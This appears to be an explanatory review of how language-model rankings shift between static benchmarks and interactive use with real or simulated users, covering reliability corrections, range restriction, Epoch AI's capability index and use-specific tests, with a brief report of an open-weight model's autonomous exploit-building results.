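Simulated users follow a script, while real people leave things out, add their own ideas and sometimes ignore the answer. To test models with real people, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, used 396 questions from five MMLU subjects: three levels of mathematics, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. Participants recruited online answered questions with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some tried each question on their own first, while others started with the chatbot. The main analysis covers 650 participants, and the full dataset has 7,336 conversations.

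The researchers also tested each model alone in two ways. In one, the model could give only the letter of an option, as in many MMLU leaderboards. In the other, it could answer the same question freely, and GPT-4o extracted its choice. The letter-only scores differed from users' scores with the same model by an average of 21 points, and the free-answer scores differed by 10. About half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and real use therefore disappears when the model can write out its answer, even without a conversation.

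GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when both answered freely on their own. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points for those who went directly to the chatbot and to 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. The ranking of the two models didn't change.

A simple calculation shows why the gap could shrink this way. Suppose that people submit the model's answer a share w of the time and otherwise rely on their own knowledge, which is equally good in both groups. If m is the model's accuracy and u the user's, their joint accuracy is

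wm + (1 − w)u

The users' own contribution is the same for both models and cancels out, so the gap becomes w × 25 points. A gap of 9 corresponds to w = 0.36, and a gap of 5 to w = 0.20. People who already have an answer plausibly rely less on the model. Under these assumptions, users can shrink a gap between two models but never reverse it. For a reversal, the lower-scoring model would have to work better with people, for example by asking about missing details or explaining its answers more clearly.

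People did more than choose between two answers in the conversations. The user copied the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. They had another copy of GPT-4o label the transcripts. According to its labels, the model gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, so the user must have ignored or misread it. The model gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

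Users were partly responsible for the failures in the last two groups. In 69% of the 300 conversations, the user's first real question was not a close copy of the original, and users often left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem. A better model might have asked for the missing number, but it couldn't have solved the problem without it.

Users also corrected models, especially the weaker one. Accuracy was higher with users than with the model alone on 44% of the questions for Llama but only 15% for GPT-4o. It was lower on 39% for Llama and 57% for GPT-4o. This is another reason the gap was smaller, since users have more to correct when a model makes more mistakes.

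ChatBench compares only two models, so it can't show how often conversation with users changes a ranking. Its subjects also mostly require reasoning. Users might affect the gap differently in law or history, where someone who doesn't know a fact is less likely to notice when the model gets it wrong.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three models with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read scenarios describing everyday medical situations, named the conditions that might be involved, and used them to decide what kind of care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right kind of care, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used one of the models, while a control group used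 whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. They then checked how often a model mentioned at least one relevant condition during its conversations with participants, and what the participants wrote down afterwards:

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
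|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

The average falls in two stages, the first being a drop from 95% to about 69% between the first and second columns of results. A model can fail at this stage because the user left out symptoms or because it misinterpreted what the user wrote. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model recommended emergency care to one and lying down in a dark room to the other.

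The second stage comes after the model has mentioned a relevant condition. No more than 34.5% of participants in any of the three groups named one in their final answer, so about half of the correct suggestions did not make it into the final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants had to choose among them without medical training. Participants in the control group were more likely to name a relevant condition than those who used a model.

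The order of the models changes from column to column. Command R+ is last when tested alone, first in conversation and last again in the final answers. In conversation it leads GPT-4o by 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.3, and Llama 3 by less, so neither lead is reliable. The change in the gap between Llama 3 and Command R+ is much clearer: Llama 3 led by 8.4 points alone and trailed by 6.2 in conversation, a change of 14.6 points with a standard error of roughly 4.4. Conversation evidently removed most or all of Llama 3's lead, but it is unclear whether it put Command R+ ahead. With only ten scenarios, a different set might give a different result.

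A model that lists many possibilities can also easily meet the standard of mentioning a relevant condition. That could explain why Command R+ came first in conversation, and it would also fit its last place in the final answers. Without users, GPT-4o chose the right kind of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. With users, these differences mostly disappeared, and no group differed significantly from the control group.

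Tests with simulated users would not have predicted these results. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated users named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The scenarios they did poorly on also differed from those people found hard. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem with their simulated user. Before it was trained on real conversations, its results with GPT-4o correlated at 0.41 with real users' accuracy on individual questions, lower than the 0.49 for GPT-4o's free-text answers alone. Training raised the correlation to 0.63.

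This limits what Laban and colleagues' experiment can show about rankings in real use. They treat the simulated user as a way to study how models behave, which it does well because every model faces a user with the same habits. A model that does well with this orderly user might do worse with a person who never mentions the most important symptom.

### A general drop and a changed order

A model can lose a third of its score without losing its place. Suppose that model P scores higher than model Q with a single prompt, and that each keeps some share of its score in conversation. Write s for the single-turn scores and r for the shares. Q overtakes P only if

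r_Q / r_P > s_P / s_Q

In Laban and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 78.1 over the six tasks with the original prompts and GPT-4.1 averages 76.2, so s_P/s_Q is 1.025. Gemini keeps 60.5% of its score in conversation and GPT-4.1 keeps 64.3%. The ratio of these shares is 1.06, which is greater than 1.025, so GPT-4.1 moves ahead. Llama 3.1 8B averages 43.3 with the original prompts, so it would have to score higher in conversation than with those prompts to overtake Gemini.

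Closely matched models can therefore change places even when conversation affects them almost equally, while models far apart keep their order unless one of them suffers much more. Sorted by this distinction, the results look quite different from a list of falling scores:

| Comparison | What happened to the scores | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|
| CK-Arena and questions from its transcripts | Not on a common scale | Nearly the same, but apparently for only four models |
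| Split instructions, average of six tasks | Fell for every model | Nearly the same |
| Split instructions, tools and maths | Fell for every model | Clearly changed |
| ChatBench, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | Gap shrank from 25 points to 9 or 5 | The same |
| Medical advice, relevant conditions | Fell for all three models | Changed, but within the margin of error |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, opening messages and conversations | Got worse for every model | Mostly the same, with two large falls |

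When the content is the same, the only clear change in the models' ranking comes from tasks that require tool calls or arithmetic. For knowledge of concepts, the only direct comparison is between CK-Arena and its own transcripts, and the ranking hardly changed. For broad factual and academic knowledge, ChatBench found a much smaller gap between its two models in conversation, but the same model did better.

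## How to tell whether rankings really differ, and what to report

Two tests will rarely rank a group of models in exactly the same order, even if both measure the same ability. Repeating either test with new questions would also change the order a little. A disagreement between two tests needs an explanation only if it is larger than the disagreement between two runs of the same test with different questions.

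### Correcting for unreliable scores

Reliability expresses how well a test agrees with itself, usually as a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its items into two random halves, scoring every model on both and correlating the results. Half a test is noisier than the whole, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula, 2h / (1 + h), to estimate the whole test's reliability from the correlation h between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the whole test has a reliability of about 0.80. For a game, the halves would be two separate sets of games.

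Errors in either test weaken the correlation between them. The standard correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Suppose a knowledge test has a reliability of 0.8, a word game has a reliability of 0.6, and the models' scores on the two correlate at 0.60. Even if the tests measured exactly the same thing, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.8 × 0.6), or 0.69, so the observed 0.60 is close to the highest value to expect. Dividing 0.60 by 0.69 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.87. That still leaves a quarter of the variance unshared, so some differences in rank could be real.

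*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the correction to automated judges, notes that it is exact for Pearson correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, and that it assumes independent errors. If the same language model grades both tests and favors one model's style, the errors are not independent, and the two tests will seem to agree more than they do.

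Dividing by a number below 1 also widens the uncertainty interval. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89. The correction changes that to −0.07 to 1.29, before allowing for errors in the reliabilities. The formula can easily produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives an example with two measures of training images in 100 categories. With reliabilities estimated from only two training runs, the corrected correlation was outside the possible range in 70 of the categories. In a simulation with 500 units, where the reliability estimates were much better, the correction cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

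Some studies, such as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), replace impossible values above 1 with 1. This keeps a table tidy, but readers may mistake a badly estimated reliability for perfect agreement. In the 2026 study, results for short questionnaires depended on the minimum reliability required for inclusion.

CK-Arena is an extreme case because the win rates in its six-model comparison varied no more than they would by chance. The estimated reliability is therefore zero, and the formula can't be used. Whether the correlation between these win rates and MMLU scores were high or low, it wouldn't show whether the game and the benchmark measure different abilities.

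### Crowding at the top

Measurement error is most likely to change a ranking when models score close together. For example, one model might answer 95% of GPQA Diamond's questions correctly in the long run and another 94%. With 198 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points if their errors are independent, so the weaker model would score higher roughly one time in three.

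Faulty questions can also distort small differences in score. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised a set of older benchmarks and inspected every error the models made. In most of the original versions, wrong answer keys or bad questions caused the majority of the errors. If two models score 97% and 98% on such a benchmark, the second may only have matched more of the wrong answer keys. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, so cleaning can uncover differences that the faulty questions hid.

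Results on small benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), most mathematics benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but the measure of how well a benchmark separates models had a wide 95% interval, 0.54 to 1.19, for AIME 2024, a 30-question competition.

Two tests can agree very well over all models and still disagree about the best ones. Statisticians call this range restriction. If two tests correlate at r in the whole population, the correlation in a selected group is about

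r(group) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of the group's scores on the test used for selection, divided by the spread in the population. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equally large deviations at every level.

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,272 models on 56 of MMLU's subjects. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. If the leading models' scores are only a fifth as spread out as those of the whole population, a correlation of 0.916 falls to about 0.42 among them. It falls because their scores vary less, even though the underlying relationship between the subjects is the same.

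Reliability falls in the same way. If we treat DepthCharge's four subjects as parts of one test, the average score has a reliability of about 0.80 for all five models, but only about 0.12 for the four in Sheppert's comparison with MMLU. Dropping one weak model therefore removed most of the evidence that the test could rank the others. Anyone who publishes a rank correlation should also report the range of the models' scores and a separate correlation for the models readers are likely to choose between.

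### A design that would settle the matter

A convincing experiment would test all four combinations of content and format, using the same topics in each. If the topic were monkeys and apes, one set of questions would cover facts such as diet and habitat, and another would cover how the two groups differ. Each model would answer both sets twice, once as separate questions and once in conversation, with the same kind of written answer and the same grader throughout. Every model would also need the same conversation partner, because otherwise a model could score higher just because its partner was better.

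Earlier, an invented model P led model Q by 4 points on broad single questions and trailed it by 6 in a game about concepts. Suppose now that the other two cells are known as well:

| P's lead over Q | Single questions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Broad facts | +4 | +3 |
| Structure of a concept | +1 | −6 |

P loses 3 points when only the content changes and 1 when only the format changes. If the two effects added up, P would lose 4 points when both change and the models would tie, but it loses 10. The other 6 points come from the combination, perhaps because P understands concepts in a written test but can't use them while following a discussion. Neither "P lacks depth" nor "P is bad at conversation" would describe this result well.

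Each cell would need at least two runs with new items or new games to estimate reliability. Researchers would check whether models differ in how much they gain or lose from one cell to another, and whether the same differences appear in the second run.

The number of models matters just as much. If two tests correlate at 0.80 across ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95, which covers both strong disagreement and near-identical rankings. With 50 models, it narrows to about 0.67 to 0.88. But the models have to be distinct. Xie and colleagues studied 4,272 models, but about 98% were community variants, mostly derived from a small set of closely related base models. Fifty distinct models near the frontier probably don't exist at any one time, so the experiment would have to include several generations and report the newest separately.

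Finally, evaluators need to check whether each test predicts some outside measure, because two reliable tests might rank models differently without giving a buyer any reason to prefer one ranking. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared 160 benchmark results with 55 categories of human judgement. Many benchmarks correlated strongly with the judgements overall, but ratings of language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks. Those two categories would be good places to look for abilities that standard benchmarks miss.

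However, that study had only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so about 370 of its 8,800 pairings of a benchmark with a category would match exactly by chance. A study with enough models could measure how much an interactive test improves predictions of users' success. For example, if a knowledge test and a game each correlate at 0.80 with users' success, and at 0.87 with each other, either one alone explains 64% of the variation in success, and both together explain about 68%. The game would then be a good test on its own but would add little to the knowledge score.

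### What the scores measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A test can be reliable without it. Counting the words in each model's answers would produce very repeatable scores, but those scores wouldn't show which model knows how monkeys differ from apes.

Much recent work finds benchmarks weak in this respect. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that benchmarks often make demands their designers didn't intend. It cites an earlier analysis that found poorly defined abilities and unclear links between an ability and the questions meant to test it. Basic quality can also be a problem. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. The other four didn't provide enough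 information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The more strongly scores on different tests correlate, the more likely it is that a benchmark measures general capability rather than a distinct ability. Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between MMLU subjects, and Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in STEM and in other subjects. Both results suggest a strong general factor, meaning a common influence on all the scores. Studies of wider sets of benchmarks disagree on the number of factors. As Zhou and colleagues recount, Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

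Such a factor could reflect little more than model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tested this on the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after subtracting the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict.

Size therefore explains some but clearly not all of the general factor. The rest might come from other things that improve many abilities at once, such as more or better training data. Whatever its cause, the factor justifies an overall score, because a model's results on some tests help predict its results on others. But MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard consist of static questions, so correlations within them can't show whether the factor extends to conversation.

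Xie and colleagues also show how an analysis can partly assume a general factor. They define general ability as the set of scores closest on average to the scores in all the subjects, and their method pulls each subject's estimates towards it. This makes sense for a subject with only 91 questions, where information from related subjects reduces noise. It is less suitable for finding out whether a subject, or a new kind of test, measures something different.

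### One index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. The statistical model estimates all three together and doesn't require every model to take every benchmark. If one model has results on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has results on 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

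A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models well near its own difficulty but hardly at all far above it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula gives expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Models with ECIs of 169 and 174 would differ by about 4 points on WeirdML but by less than half a point on ARC-AGI, where both would score above 99%.

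In late October 2026, the leading models' scores were too close for their exact order to mean much. Mantell and Stewart report 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models.

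Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. By that method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 but only a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5. These probabilities are much more useful than ranks because they show whether a model in second place is clearly behind or nearly tied.

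The index works best for comparing models over long periods. Individual benchmarks saturate within a few years, but the index links old benchmarks to new ones, which keeps models on the same scale. Pooling many benchmarks also reduces the influence of any one faulty question or lucky result. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over the previous record therefore equals about four months of progress.

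But the index depends on modelling choices, particularly for high scores. Before fitting, Epoch AI changes any score of 100% to 99.9%, because the statistical model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the index's formula, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI, taken alone, would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would place it only 22 points above. Including other benchmarks reduces this effect, but a nearly perfect score is poor evidence of how far a model's ability exceeds a test's difficulty.

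The spacing of the scale is also disputed. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The forum post *General capability* objects that these intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, as they do for IQ. This is a reasonable objection to reading much into the speed of progress, but it matters less for rankings, because stretching part of the scale wouldn't change the order.

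The index's biggest limitation for interactive tests is that it excludes benchmarks that use Elo ratings, because Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1. CK-Arena and LivingArena couldn't contribute in their present form. If conversation does draw on abilities that static tests miss, an index without interactive tests can't detect this. Adding a few probably wouldn't help, since the statistical model gives each language model only one capability score and would treat its unusual results in conversation as noise.

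### A profile

A profile reports several abilities separately, most simply by calculating the index for one domain at a time. Lee writes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall when it first appeared on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks. A programmer and a mathematician would choose different models, even though all these benchmarks use the same kind of static or automatically graded task.

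Zhou and colleagues build a more detailed profile from the questions. They wrote rubrics that describe increasing levels of demand on 19 dimensions. Some of these are mental abilities, such as verbal comprehension or metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and others are kinds of knowledge. A third group covers a question's length, how unusual it is, and how hard its answer is to guess, which can make it harder but don't belong to any ability. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to label every question.

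The researchers then plot how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand. If it answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its ability on that scale is about 3. The same levels apply to every benchmark, so a score of 3 can be interpreted without comparing the model to others in the study. Factor analysis and the ECI instead place each model relative to a population.

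Knowing a question's demands and a model's abilities also helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. A question that needs level 4 knowledge of chemistry and level 1 reasoning should be hard for a model whose knowledge of chemistry reaches only level 3, however well it reasons. Zhou and colleagues train separate statistical models, called assessors, to predict from a question's demands whether a given language model will answer it correctly. Unlike the earlier factor analyses, the assessors make predictions for individual questions that the language model has never seen. The researchers compare their scales with simpler alternatives, including Bloom's taxonomy and a single difficulty rating, which is the right comparison because 19 dimensions are worth using only if they predict better than one.

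The best argument for a profile is that it can explain why models rank in a different order on a new test. If a model drops from second to fifth, the labels may show that the new test requires more specialised knowledge or that its questions are harder to guess. DepthCharge and MMLU differ in both respects. Someone with a profile could predict the new order from these differences, then check whether any disagreement remained that only the conversation could explain.

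However, a profile is reliable only if its labels are. Huber and Niklaus found that people and language models agreed much less on the type of knowledge a task needs than on the mental process. Zhou and colleagues check GPT-4o's labels against human ones and repeat the labelling with two other language models, which reduces the risk that the scales reflect one model's biases. Conversations are harder to label because the difficulty of a turn in the undercover game depends on what five other players have just said, whereas a fixed question has the same demands for everyone. Someone would have to label each turn after the game, and a model that played badly might have made its own later turns harder.

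### A test for one use

A law firm that wants help with contracts can test models on contracts, without needing a theory of general capability. Because the test resembles the work, its scores are the most direct basis for choosing a model.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own jobs, in five areas, and graded them by the standards that apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The tasks included graphic design and planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra later took the same kind of test, and Hong reports that they didn't meet the standard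 either.

The best models still fell short of this standard, but their positions on the ECI could not have shown this because the index doesn't mark which score is "good enough to replace an employee". The order of the models is much less certain than this shortfall. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. Fable 5.1 and Astra could therefore differ considerably even though they tied.

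Larger tests of professional work have the same difficulty at the top. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, which has tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours:

| Model | Score on APEX-Agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |
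| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% ± 5.1 |

If the margins are 95% intervals, Sonnet 5.5 is clearly ahead of Opus 5, but the data don't show whether it differs from Opus 5.5. The most surprising result is that Gemini 3.7 Flash is within a point of Fable 5.1, because even the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was 9 points behind Fable 5.1 on the ECI. A buyer of software for consultants might learn something from this result that the ECI doesn't show, although the margins are wide enough that Fable 5.1 could be several points ahead.

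To be valid, such a test should predict success in the work as well as resemble it, for example by predicting how often lawyers accept a draft without changes. The study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues shows why this needs checking, because the models scored high without users but the people who used them did not. Epoch AI's tasks also leave out human help, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would work with a colleague who explains things badly.

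A use-specific test also goes out of date quickly and covers little. The law firm would have to build a new one for tax advice, and anyone who wanted to combine hundreds of such tests to show a trend would need some version of the index.

### Which decisions a changed order would affect

Choosing a model is the decision most sensitive to rank, but ranking two models in the wrong order matters only as much as the gap between them. If their true success rates differ by one percentage point, picking the wrong one means about one more failure per hundred tasks, and price or speed may matter more. In Laban and colleagues' tool-calling tasks, two models that tied with a single prompt were 36 points apart in conversation. A buyer who relied on the single-prompt score could have chosen the much weaker one for conversational use. A shortlist is less sensitive to rank than a final choice, and the 22%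 of the top 50 that changed in Paquin and Jain's audit of MMLU would matter mainly to someone who considered only the models on that list.

A change in the order of models hardly affects the tracking of progress. The ECI trend follows the best score at each date, so it would look much the same if two models released in the same month swapped places. A difference in rates of improvement would matter far more. If scores on static tests rose by 14 points a year while the ability to handle conversation rose by half as much, every model might keep its rank, but the index would become increasingly misleading about what users could do with the models. Detecting this would require running the same interactive test on several generations of models.

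Whether a model crosses a risk threshold depends on its own capability level and has little to do with how other models rank. A regulator who looked only at the top of the ranking would have missed GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and roughly level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Yet Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

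For such decisions, an evaluator should look for the conditions in which a model does best, because a malicious user will look for them too. If a model seems harmless on separate questions but succeeds when it can use tools and correct its mistakes over many turns, the evaluator should rely on the interactive result, whether or not the ranking changes.
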